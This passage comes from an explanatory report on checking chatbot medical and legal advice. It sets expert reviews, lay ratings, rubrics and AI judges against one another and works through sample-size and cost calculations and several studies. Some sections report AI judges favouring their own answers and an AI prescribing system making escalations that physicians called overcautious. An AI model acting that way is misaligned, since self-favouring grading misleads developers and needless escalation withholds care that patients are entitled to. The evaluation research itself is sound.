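Nobody has shown that chatbot advice is better than no advice for people in this position. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI have worse legal outcomes, though that comparison could be misleading if those people had weaker cases to begin with. As a compromise, some reformers propose letting a chatbot give specific advice after it passes an independent test of its competence.

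Researchers can ask lawyers whether the advice is correct and safe for the person who asked, and separately whether a chatbot should have given it, so that the answers aren't confused. Lawyers' training gives them authority on the first question, but people who would otherwise go without help have as much claim to be heard on the second, provided they know how often the advice is wrong.

### When the lay rating should count for more

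A lay rating should outweigh an expert's when experts consider both answers safe and correct, and the answers differ only in how well they suit the user's understanding, circumstances or goals.

| What the rating is about | Whose judgment should count for more |
|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | Experts |
| Whether a warning or deadline is missing | Experts |
| Whether readers can understand the answer | Lay people, preferably tested on what they understood |
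| Whether someone could carry out the advice | People in a similar situation |
| Which of two acceptable options suits a person's goals | That person, once experts have ruled out the unsafe ones |

Two new replies to the woman with the sore calf might both tell her to have the leg examined that day and explain when to call an ambulance. One describes "unilateral swelling suggestive of deep vein thrombosis", while the other says she may have a blood clot. A physician might prefer the first for its precision. But the developer should choose the second if more patients understand from it that they need to go that day.

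The same reasoning applies to a client who has a strong claim but would rather accept a smaller settlement than spend a year in court. Her lawyer can tell her what the claim is probably worth and whether the offer is unusually low. A chatbot answer that fits her wish to settle isn't worse because the lawyer would have gone to court. But if the answer put the claim at half its real value, her satisfaction with the settlement is based on a mistake, and the lawyer's rating should count for more.

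## How many expert reviews does it take to correct user ratings, and what do they cost?

About 200 expert reviews are enough for a fair estimate of the average score experts would give a chatbot's answers, and they might cost $2,500. Finding a dangerous error that occurs in one answer in a hundred takes more reviews, and checking every answer takes at least one review per answer. User ratings can replace some expert reviews, but not many unless they closely follow the experts' scores.

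Expert anchoring means using a limited set of expert judgments to correct or restrict what a developer concludes from user ratings. It has three main designs. Under an expert veto, experts check every answer, and user satisfaction counts only among the answers that pass. With a calibration sample, experts score a random selection of answers, and the developer uses the scores to correct the average user rating. With routing, experts mainly review the answers that look risky or uncertain.

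### An expert veto

Suppose a chatbot drafts three replies to the woman with the sore calf.

| Reply | User score | Expert verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Long and soothing, no mention of a clot | 4.6 | Fail |
| Says in plain words to have the leg examined today | 4.1 | Pass |
| Gives the same advice in technical language | 3.5 | Pass |

User ratings alone would select the soothing reply. Under a veto the plain one wins, and users still decide between the two safe replies.

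A veto can mislead a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot unless the developer also compares their pass rates. Suppose 80 of version A's 100 answers pass and users like 90 percent of those, while 96 of version B's 100 answers pass and users like 85 percent of those. Version A has higher satisfaction among passing answers, but it gives only 72 answers that are both safe and liked, compared with about 82 for version B.

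Utah is using a veto in a real medical service, although the AI system there renews prescriptions and doesn't answer general questions. The state's pilot with Doctronic began in January 2026 and covers about 190 common drugs. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results, which are the basis for the figures below.

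| What happened | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, physician wanted more information | 6 |
| AI escalated the case, physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated the case, physician thought this overcautious | 9 |

A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one physician approved. This method favors the system, because a second review could turn a doubt into an approval but not the reverse. Second physicians might have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved.

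The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that nobody planned an independent evaluation, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has since begun one. The regulator welcomed the overcautious escalations as appropriate for a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

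Doctronic's co-founder says repeat use is "off the charts", but returning patients can't easily tell whether a prescription renewal should have waited for a blood test.

Physicians have this veto only in the first phase. In the second, they will review decisions after the fact, so they can correct the system but can't stop a particular prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). That reason will no longer apply once the first phase ends.

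Garfield, an AI-based law firm in England, has a similar plan. Its named solicitor, Philip Young, reviews all of the system's output, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Episode 31*. He said in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that he would move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the documents. The SRA, which regulates solicitors, still holds the firm's named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces.

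### A calibration sample

A developer with 20,000 user-rated answers can't easily have physicians read them all, but she can have them read 200. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling: take a cheap measurement of everything and an expensive one of a random few. The two measurements combine like this:

corrected average = expert average in the sample + b × (user average for all answers − user average in the sample)

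Here b is the number of points by which the expert score tends to rise when the user score rises by one. Suppose that the experts' average for the 200 answers is 3.2, that users gave those same answers 4.3 and all 20,000 answers 4.2, and that b is 0.5. Users liked the sampled answers slightly more than usual, so the experts' average is probably slightly too high as well:

3.2 + 0.5 × (4.2 − 4.3) = 3.15

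How generously users rate overall doesn't affect the result. If every user rating had been one point higher, both user averages would have risen by one point and the difference between them would have stayed the same.

How much the user ratings improve the estimate depends on ρ, the correlation between user and expert scores across individual answers. We can split the variation in expert scores, σ², into two parts. User scores predict a share ρ² of it, and the developer can average that part over all N answers. The remaining share, 1 − ρ², shows up only in the n answers that experts have read. The variance of the corrected average is therefore

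σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

where N includes the n reviewed answers. Without user ratings it would be σ²/n. Dividing σ² by the new variance gives the number of expert reviews that would have been equally precise on their own. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this the effective sample size. For ρ = 0.3, n = 200 and N = 20,000, it is

1 / (0.91/200 + 0.09/20,000) ≈ 220

The last column below assumes that expert scores have a standard deviation of one point.

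| Correlation (ρ) | What 200 reviews are worth | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±0.14 |
| 0.3 | 220 | ±0.13 |
| 0.5 | 266 | ±0.12 |
| 0.8 | 546 | ±0.08 |

At a correlation of 0.3 between user and expert ratings, the 20,000 user ratings reduce uncertainty as much as 20 more expert reviews would. Collecting a million more user ratings would barely help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is in the part of the expert ratings that user ratings don't predict.

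Real correlations may well be at the low end. In the test by Afolabi and colleagues, the correlation between lay trust and physicians' accuracy scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.47, depending on the model. Combining 200 expert reviews with 20,000 lay ratings would give an estimate as precise as 200 expert reviews alone at the bottom of that range, and 256 at the top. Those correlations used averages over ten lay raters, and one user's click would normally predict physicians' scores less well.

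Calibration corrects the average user rating but doesn't help to choose between individual answers. It multiplies every user score by the same positive number and shifts it by the same amount, which leaves the order unchanged, so the soothing reply about the sore calf would still rank first.

### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers have developed the same idea under the name prediction-powered inference. They usually get the cheap scores from an AI model, but the mathematics applies equally to lay ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a variance formula that matches the one above once its N is redefined to include the reviewed answers. Its rule of thumb is that, when cheap scores far outnumber expert reviews, the number of reviews needed falls by a fraction of about ρ². A correlation of 0.3 therefore reduces the number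 by about 9 percent, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by about 64 percent.

The original version of the method added the average gap between expert and user scores to the user average, which is the same as setting b to 1. That can make the estimate less precise when user scores are a poor guide to expert scores. If the two vary equally and their correlation is 0.3, the formula in Chen and colleagues' paper implies that 200 expert reviews combined with user scores would be only as precise as about 142 expert reviews alone, so the developer would have done better to ignore the users. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing b from the data, which makes the estimate essentially never less precise than one from the expert reviews alone.

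In an earlier study, *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined human judgments of summaries and answers with automatic scores, such as how many words a text shared with a reference answer. Their method cut costs by only 7 to 13 percent, even though they proved that no unbiased method using the same scores could do better in the worst case.

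Developers often care more about whether a new version is better than the old one than about its exact score. They can have both versions answer the same questions and measure the difference in ratings within each pair of answers. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the share of expert reviews saved is roughly the squared correlation between the differences in the cheaper ratings and those in the expert ratings. They tested this on machine translation. Because the correlation is squared, ratings that are consistently backwards are useful too. If users reliably preferred the worse of two answers, a developer who had discovered this from a calibration sample could predict the experts' choice by reversing the users' choice.

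### When lay ratings cost money

Users who click a thumbs-up work for nothing, but survey participants have to be paid. Let an expert review cost 1 and a lay rating cost r. Then n reviews and N ratings cost n + rN, and the cheapest mixture for a given precision is the one that makes the product of cost and variance as small as possible:

(n + rN) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

The smallest value this can take is

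(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√r)²

The product is 1 for experts alone, so paying for both expert reviews and lay ratings saves money only when √(1 − ρ²) + ρ√r is below 1. The table assumes that one expert review costs as much as 40 lay ratings.

| Correlation (ρ) | √(1 − ρ²) + ρ√r | Cost compared with experts alone | Answers with a lay rating per expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.001 | 100.3% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 89% | 3.7 |
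| 0.8 | 0.726 | 53% | 8.4 |

Adding lay ratings saves money only if their correlation with expert ratings is above about 0.31. At a correlation of 0.8, a developer can get the precision of 200 expert reviews from 87 expert reviews and 735 lay ratings, which costs 47 percent less.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the same best mixture in a more general form. It also shows that if the cheap rater's typical squared error is larger than the variance of the expert scores, the developer should ask the expert every time. Lay ratings that are a full point too high could have an error that large even if they rank the answers correctly, so the developer should rescale them first.

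A developer needs expert reviews to estimate ρ before she can decide. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the first 200 reviews for this when they have no similar dataset to estimate it from. With 200 reviews, an observed correlation of 0.3 means the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.17 and 0.42. That range includes the break-even point, so she could make the wrong decision, but she would lose little because even at 0.42 the saving is only about 5 percent.

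### Sending risky cases to experts

Routing directs expert reviews to the ordinary ratings that are most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied routing to the preference labels that developers use for training, each of which is a choice between two answers.

An AI model first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for pairs in which the reward model scored the answer labelled better only slightly higher than the other, or no higher, because a label that conflicts with the rest of the data is often wrong. They reversed the labels with the strongest conflicts and had people relabel pairs where the conflict was slightly weaker. Then they repeated the process with the improved labels. On two general datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries, this produced labels about as accurate as full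 human labelling with 6 to 7 percent of the human effort.

The human labels in those datasets were ordinary preferences, so the experiment shows how to reproduce people's preferences cheaply but doesn't show how to correct them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) similarly routes doubtful pairs, but to a stronger AI model.

A reward model's uncertainty is a poor way to find errors that users don't suspect. If nearly every user likes the soothing reply about the sore calf, a model trained on their ratings will rate it highly with little uncertainty, and no physician will see it. A medical developer could avoid this by also choosing replies for review by subject, so that every reply about chest pain or swelling in one leg goes to a physician, however well users rated it. A legal service could do the same with every reply that involves a deadline.

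Complaints from lay raters can also help. In an earlier example, 20 of 1,000 answers were faulty, and lay raters flagged 12 of the faulty answers and 137 sound ones. The table assumes that experts recognise every fault they see.

| What experts read | Reviews | Faulty answers found (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 149 | 3 |
| Everything lay raters flagged | 149 | 12 |
| Everything flagged and a tenth of the rest | 234 | 13 |
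| Everything | 1,000 | 20 |

A developer finds faults four times as fast by reading flagged answers as by reading answers at random. But a developer who read only the flagged answers would conclude that 12 answers in 1,000 were faulty, when the true number was 20.

The random tenth of the unflagged answers corrects this. Each answer in it represents ten, so a fault found there counts as ten in the total. The estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. It would be 12 if that tenth contained no faults and 32 if it contained two. The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues works on the same principle. Every answer has some chance of going to the expert, doubtful answers have a higher chance, and the method weights each correction by the inverse of that chance.

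The most successful test was to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, both now old models, in Chatbot Arena comparisons. Routing reached the target precision with about 40 percent of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed, but both raters were AI models. Gains were smaller when people had judged whether answers were correct and supported by a source. In that case, sending doubtful cases to the expensive rater was only slightly better than choosing cases at random. The cheap rater was fairly accurate on average, but its stated uncertainty was a poor guide to which cases it had judged wrongly. Lay raters who are sure of a wrong answer would cause the same problem.

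### Errors too rare for a small sample

An average can be precise while a dangerous error goes unseen. If 1 percent of answers contain such an error, the chance that n random reviews include none of them is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, that has to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The developer needs 299 reviews. With 200, she would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no case at all.

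| Share of answers with the error | Random reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the reviewer notices the error when it comes up. If physicians notice it 60 percent of the time, as in the invented panel earlier, the developer would need 498 reviews instead of 299. Estimating a rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point either way, rather than just seeing one case, would take about 1,520 reviews.

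User ratings hardly reduce the number of expert reviews needed. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the correlation for a yes-or-no judgment from the detection rate, the specificity and how common the fault is. For the lay flags in the example above, the correlation is about 0.18, so calibration would save 3 percent of the expert reviews. The same flags made routing four times as fast, so they are much more useful for deciding what experts should read than for estimating the fault rate.

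If physicians find no serious errors in 250 random cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2 percent. The first phase of the Utah pilot has 250 patients, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits.

Accounts of the second phase differ. Healthesystems says that physicians will review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, while Fierce Healthcare says that Doctronic will sample 10 percent of cases. The difference matters because finding no errors in 1,000 reviews would rule out error rates above about 0.3 percent, while finding none in 100 would rule out only rates above about 3 percent. The chair of the medical board, Alan Smith, said he was "very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths". Small samples partly justify that fear, although the state says it had received no reports of serious safety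 incidents after about three months.

### What physicians charge

Mercor recruits professionals to evaluate and train AI systems. Its *Medical Expert* listing, from about 2025, offered American physicians $130 to $150 an hour, plus a $30 bonus for top performers. Its *Medical Doctor* listing, online in May 2026, offered $130. There is no equally clear figure for lawyers, so a developer of legal AI would have to use their own rate in the calculations below.

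At $150 an hour and an assumed five minutes per answer, one expert review costs $12.50. A lay rating at a fortieth of that costs about 31 cents, or 75 seconds of work at $15 an hour. A physician who looks up a drug interaction could easily take half an hour, which would make every cost in the table six times as high.

| Purpose | Reviews | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of one version | 200 | 17 | $2,500 |
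| 95% chance of seeing a 1% error | 299 | 25 | $3,740 |
| The same chance in each of 20 medical fields | 5,980 | 498 | $74,750 |
| Veto on 20,000 answers, one physician each | 20,000 | 1,667 | $250,000 |
| Veto on 20,000 answers, three physicians each | 60,000 | 5,000 | $750,000 |

A large AI company can easily afford to estimate an average. If lay and expert ratings had a correlation of 0.8, adding paid lay ratings would cut the cost from $2,500 to about $1,320, but the saving of about $1,180 might not cover the time spent organising them. The savings would be worthwhile if the developer wanted a much more precise estimate or repeated the exercise often.

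Reviewing is expensive because it has to cover many fields. A sample of 200 answers spread evenly over 20 fields has only ten in each. If a tenth of the answers about pregnancy contained a serious error, a sample of ten would have a 35 percent chance of containing none of them. Legal answers have to be divided further by jurisdiction, because a solicitor in London can't vouch for an answer about a tenancy in Texas.

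Repeating the reviews for each update also adds to the cost. A developer who releases monthly updates and wants a 95 percent chance each time of seeing an error that occurs in 1 percent of answers needs 3,588 reviews a year, or about $45,000, before dividing the reviews by field.

Some projects do without experts because of the cost. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large effort to label preference data, describes AI models with tools as the only practical alternative to paying expensive experts to judge mathematics and coding problems beyond its annotators' knowledge.

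The delay comes mostly from finding reviewers. One physician can do 200 five-minute reviews in a working week, but Kim writes in *Mercor*, a 2026 profile from an investment firm's research arm, that traditional recruiters take months to find specialists. An investor has reason to exaggerate the problem, although the company Mercor keeps a permanent listing open for clinicians because new projects start at short notice. Reviewing causes the main delay only under a veto. Six physicians working 20 hours a week would need about 14 weeks to read 20,000 answers, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

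### When a small expert sample is enough

A few hundred reviews can correct user ratings only if the experts broadly agree. Chaganty and colleagues show that noise in expensive judgments limits how much cheap scores can save, however good those scores are. In the test by Afolabi and colleagues, only about 16 percent of the variation in one physician's scores seemed to reflect real differences between answers. Even if user ratings matched the average physician's opinion perfectly, combining them with 200 single reviews of such answers would be worth no more than about 238 reviews alone.

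The developer can reduce the noise by giving raters a more concrete task. Raters in Chaganty and colleagues' study disagreed much less when they edited a summary until it was acceptable than when they scored it from 1 to 3. Editing cost about 40 cents per summary, compared with 15 cents for a score. Similarly, a physician could add the missing sentence to an answer about a sore calf instead of scoring it.

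Having several physicians review the same answer is the right safeguard when a single veto could decide what happens to it, because one person may be mistaken. It is wasteful when the goal is to estimate an average. With the same level of noise, 200 reviews of 40 answers, five physicians each, estimate the average only about as precisely as 122 reviews that each cover a different answer. It is better to spread the reviews over many answers and several physicians, with just enough answers reviewed more than once to measure how much the physicians agree.

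Experts also have to rate answers without knowing whether an AI wrote them when the developer wants an absolute score or a comparison with human professionals. In the Czech experiment, an AI label lowered ratings by half a point, which is about three times the margin of error from 200 reviews. Calibration would carry that full half point into the corrected average, and more reviews would shrink the margin of error without removing the bias.

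Experts must review a random sample of the answers the developer wants to know about, or a sample in which each answer's chance of selection is known. The sample should be drawn from both rated and unrated answers, because users who leave ratings may be unusually pleased or angry.

Finally, the sample has to come from the current model. Suppose an update raises the average user rating from 4.2 to 4.4. A developer who reused the earlier calibration would estimate that the expert average had risen from 3.15 to 3.25, even if the update made the model leave out warnings.

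Training on lay approval can also make lay ratings less informative. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers by lay score, the correlation between lay score and quality is about 0.45 across all answers. It falls to about 0.26 among the chosen answers, because their lay scores are all high and the small remaining differences are less informative about quality. Before the selection, 200 expert reviews combined with 20,000 lay ratings give as precise an estimate as 249 expert reviews alone. After it, the equivalent is about 215.

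## Can written rubrics or AI judges stand in for experts?

An expert-written rubric can replace repeated expert reviews when many answers respond to the same question and the expert can foresee how they might go wrong. AI judges, which are language models that score other models' answers, have come close to physicians in grading short factual answers, but have done badly at noticing omissions and grading legal argument.

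### Scoring many answers with one rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Suppose a physician spends an hour writing one for the question about the sore calf, with points for what a good reply should include and a penalty for dangerous advice. The table shows how the long, soothing reply and the three-sentence reply from the start score on this invented rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Long reply | Short reply |
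|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to have the leg examined that day | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tells her to call an ambulance for chest pain or shortness of breath | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Names a blood clot as a possible cause | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Acknowledges her discomfort | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Suggests waiting more than a day to see a doctor | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | | −4 | 27 |

The maximum score is 30 points, so the short reply scores 27 / 30, or 90 percent, and the long one scores −4 / 30, or about −13 percent. The long reply gains points for its sympathy but loses more for the advice to wait two weeks.

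Checking whether a reply tells a patient to have her leg examined that day takes careful reading but no medical training, because a physician has already decided that this advice matters. A language model or a lay person can therefore do the scoring.

A physician who spends an hour writing a rubric for one question could instead have read 12 replies at five minutes each. But a developer who releases monthly updates could use that rubric to score 16 replies from every version for a year, a total of 192 replies that would take the physician 16 hours to read. Rubrics save no time if every question is new, because writing one for each question would take 12 times as long as reading one answer to each.

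The weights also affect the score. A reply that met every positive criterion except the same-day examination would earn 20 of 30 points, or 67 percent. If all five positive criteria counted equally, the same reply would score 80 percent and might pass despite leaving out the most important instruction.

The rubric has no criterion for faults the physician didn't foresee. A reply could earn full marks even if it told the woman to take a friend's leftover blood thinners until her appointment, so experts still need to read some answers in full.

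### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses this method on a large scale. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 5,000 synthetic conversations about health, with detailed criteria written by clinicians. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, following instructions and similar qualities. Each is worth a number of points, which is negative for some faults. A language model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Of the graders OpenAI tested, GPT-4.1, which is now old, came closest to clinicians' judgments.

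DeLucia and colleagues used part of HealthBench to test how well AI judges assess completeness. They took 1,281 conversations in which someone who wasn't a health professional asked a single question, and counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75 percent of the clinicians' positive criteria. They weighted every criterion equally, which made little difference across the whole set, as the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.993 with scores based on the clinicians' own points.

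Three AI judges that worked through the clinicians' criteria separated complete from incomplete answers well, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so guessing gives 0.5. But GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to decide which answers were complete, so the result mostly shows that different models apply clinicians' criteria in similar ways. The researchers rightly excluded this result from their evidence on agreement with clinicians.

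### When the AI judge has no clinician's checklist

The judges did far worse on MedExpert, a set of 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had marked what each answer left out and how much harm the omission could do. They rated 34 percent of the answers as having an omission of at least moderate severity. The judges had to find these answers with a general scale or a checklist that an AI model had written.

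| Judge and method | Incomplete answers caught | Flagged answers that were incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, three-point scale | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3, three-point scale with examples | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-5 Mini, three-point scale | 52% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point scale of possible harm | 93% | 35% |
| GPT-5 Mini, AI-written checklist | 100% | 34% |

Flagging answers at random would have been right 34 percent of the time. With its checklist, GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer, but only because it flagged nearly every answer. Changing the instructions made the judges stricter or more lenient but hardly helped them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. The best AUC on MedExpert was 0.56. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90 percent of all the answers to catch 90 percent of the incomplete ones.

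OpenBioLLM, a model with extra medical training, did no better than the general ones. All three judges are small or old by current standards, so a stronger model might do better.

When an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often cited different omissions. Their reasons matched fully in 24.6 percent of such cases, partly in 45.2 percent and not at all in 30.2 percent. For example, the clinician faulted an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy for not warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The AI judge faulted it for not explaining when to stop exercising or mentioning conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

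A developer who used the judge's reasons to rewrite that answer would add several warnings but leave out the one the clinician wanted. The judge's warnings may also have been worth adding, since a clinician's list isn't necessarily complete. The percentages are also approximate, because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, matched the reasons.

The answers that judges wrongly passed are more worrying. In 49 to 77 percent of them, depending on the method, the explanation gave no sign that the judge had noticed the omission the clinician found. These judges had much the same difficulty with omissions as lay readers.

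### A judge that agrees with lay people

AI judges may also share lay people's preferences. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's choices with those of specialists and lay people. The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer them. Ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people for each subject chose the better answer. All three models are now old.

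| Share of choices that matched | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

Guessing between two answers would match a specialist's choice about half the time. Specialists agreed with one another in about three quarters of cases, and GPT-4's agreement with them was only 11 or 12 percentage points lower.

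The study is small. All the percentages for GPT-4 are multiples of 4, which suggests that each is a count out of 25 questions. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed its agreement by one question in each subject. Across both subjects, it would have agreed with lay people on 40 of 50 questions and with specialists on 31. A simple test on those counts gives a P value of about 0.05. Szymanski and colleagues report a value below 0.0001, which would be much stronger evidence, but they may have counted each person's choices separately.

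GPT-4 and the specialists also gave different reasons for their judgments. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while specialists often preferred a short answer that a client could follow. Specialists also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 didn't flag. One psychologist strongly criticised an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed with lay people because developers had trained it mostly on lay people's preferences. They didn't test this explanation, but it matters for anyone who uses an AI judge to check user ratings. Suppose users and the judge each miss 80 percent of faulty answers. If their mistakes are independent, 64 percent of the faulty answers get past both. If the judge misses the same answers as the users, 80 percent get past both, so the judge adds nothing. Its agreement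 with the users would also look like evidence that the answers were good.

### Patients, rheumatologists and an AI judge

In a German study, *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) gave people with rheumatic diseases access to ten chatbots built on GPT-4o, each meant to answer from the German clinical guideline for one disease. Over five months of real use, users rated 2,671 of the chatbots' 6,291 answers and liked 92.9 percent of those.

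An AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss:120b, rated every answer, and two rheumatologists independently rated a random sample of 100. The table shows agreement as Gwet's AC2, a statistic that is less distorted than kappa when nearly all answers get the same rating.

| What was rated | Judge and first rheumatologist | Judge and second rheumatologist |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Patient-centredness | 0.87 | 0.82 |
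| Correctness | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Completeness | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Readiness to give to patients | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty of the question | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Agreement with the guideline | 0.38 | Not rated |

The judge agreed well with physicians on several important qualities. The weak figure of 0.38 applies only to whether answers followed the guideline, and it comes from a comparison with one rheumatologist. Agreement on completeness looks much better than in the tests by DeLucia and colleagues, but the measures differ, and an answer limited to one disease and one guideline may be easier to judge. The researchers also used the rheumatologists' ratings to refine the judge's instructions, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

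High agreement on safety doesn't show that the judge can find dangerous answers. The judge flagged 11 of the 6,291 answers as potentially unsafe. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain 0.17 such answers on average, so the judge and the rheumatologists could agree almost perfectly on a sample that contained none. Only one of the 11 was confirmed as potentially unsafe by both rheumatologists. Wilhelmi and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence on how many unsafe answers the judge missed.

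The judge's ratings are also hard to reconcile with each other. The judge rated 6.0 percent of the answers as incorrect, defined as having a major error with potential for harm, but only 0.2 percent as potentially unsafe.

AI judges can be stricter than experts. One considered only 21.9 percent of the answers fully ready to give to patients, while two rheumatologists considered 93 and 86 percent ready. Patients' experience was closer to the rheumatologists' view, since 84.1 percent of the 602 survey respondents found the answers easy to understand.

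### Close agreement on short answers

AI judges have done best on questions with short, definite answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 3,800 fill-in-the-blank flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for an exam. Physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Nine AI judges then did the same.

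On 200 questions that all ten physicians had rated, the best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. An individual physician had an average kappa of 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. The plausible range for the judge's kappa is 0.62 to 0.75, so it may agree with the majority slightly more or somewhat less than a typical physician does. The other judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.62, so the choice of model matters. A majority vote of five judges scored only 0.001 higher than the best single judge.

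The judges also tended to favour their own answers. Four of the five models that both answered and judged accepted their own answers more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. That difference is large enough to decide a comparison between two models, so a developer shouldn't use a model to judge a comparison that includes its own answers. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote the answer usually had a similar bias.

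Physicians also abstained more as the questions got harder. The typical physician abstained on 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. Two of the strongest judges, including Gemini 3 Flash, never abstained. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that knows several specialties may need to abstain less often than a single physician. But a developer who wants to send doubtful answers to a physician can't identify them from these judges' verdicts.

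### Can a reference answer replace expertise?

A rater who has the correct answer can compare it with the chatbot's answer instead of working out the medicine or law. This should work best when the correct answer is a short fact, such as what kind of drug Actrapid is.

Even when raters have the correct answer, they can disagree about whether a response is close enough to it. The physicians in the flashcard study had the card's answer for guidance and still agreed with one another only 84 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. Lay raters also need time to make the comparison, and those in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues often overlooked misrepresentations of a source shown on their screens.

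Reference answers can also be out of date. One of the rheumatology chatbots followed its guideline and told a user that no JAK inhibitor drugs were specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis. That was no longer true, but a rater who compared the answer with the same guideline would have marked it correct. One user's feedback named two such drugs that had been approved, so a lay rater may occasionally know something the reference doesn't contain.

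Having the correct answer helped an AI judge very little in grading a long legal argument. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, three models took the written part of the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears disputes over public contracts. They had to write a reasoned ruling on an invented case. The official examining committee graded the rulings out of 100, and GPT-4o then graded them using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

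| Model that took the exam | Committee: total | GPT-4o: total | Committee: use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o: use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee failed all three rulings, while the AI judge would have passed them comfortably. Lowering all the judge's scores by the same amount wouldn't make them match the committee's, because the judge's scores spanned only 5 points, compared with the committee's 29, and the judge ranked a different model first.

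The AI judge and the examiners gave fairly similar scores for language and style, at least for the two better rulings. They disagreed about whether the cited provisions existed, applied to the case and supported the conclusion. The examiners at first thought the rulings were legally sound, but changed their minds on closer reading. An AI judge that relies on how a legal text looks will miss such errors, as a client would.

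The exam had only three rulings and one judge, so it can't show how AI judges perform on legal work in general. But *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* reports a similar result. Its AI judges found no difference between models where lawyers clearly favoured one.

### Which errors each substitute can catch

The choice of substitute depends on the error a developer is worried about.

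| Error | Expert-written rubric | Reference answer | AI judge without either |
|---|---|---|---|
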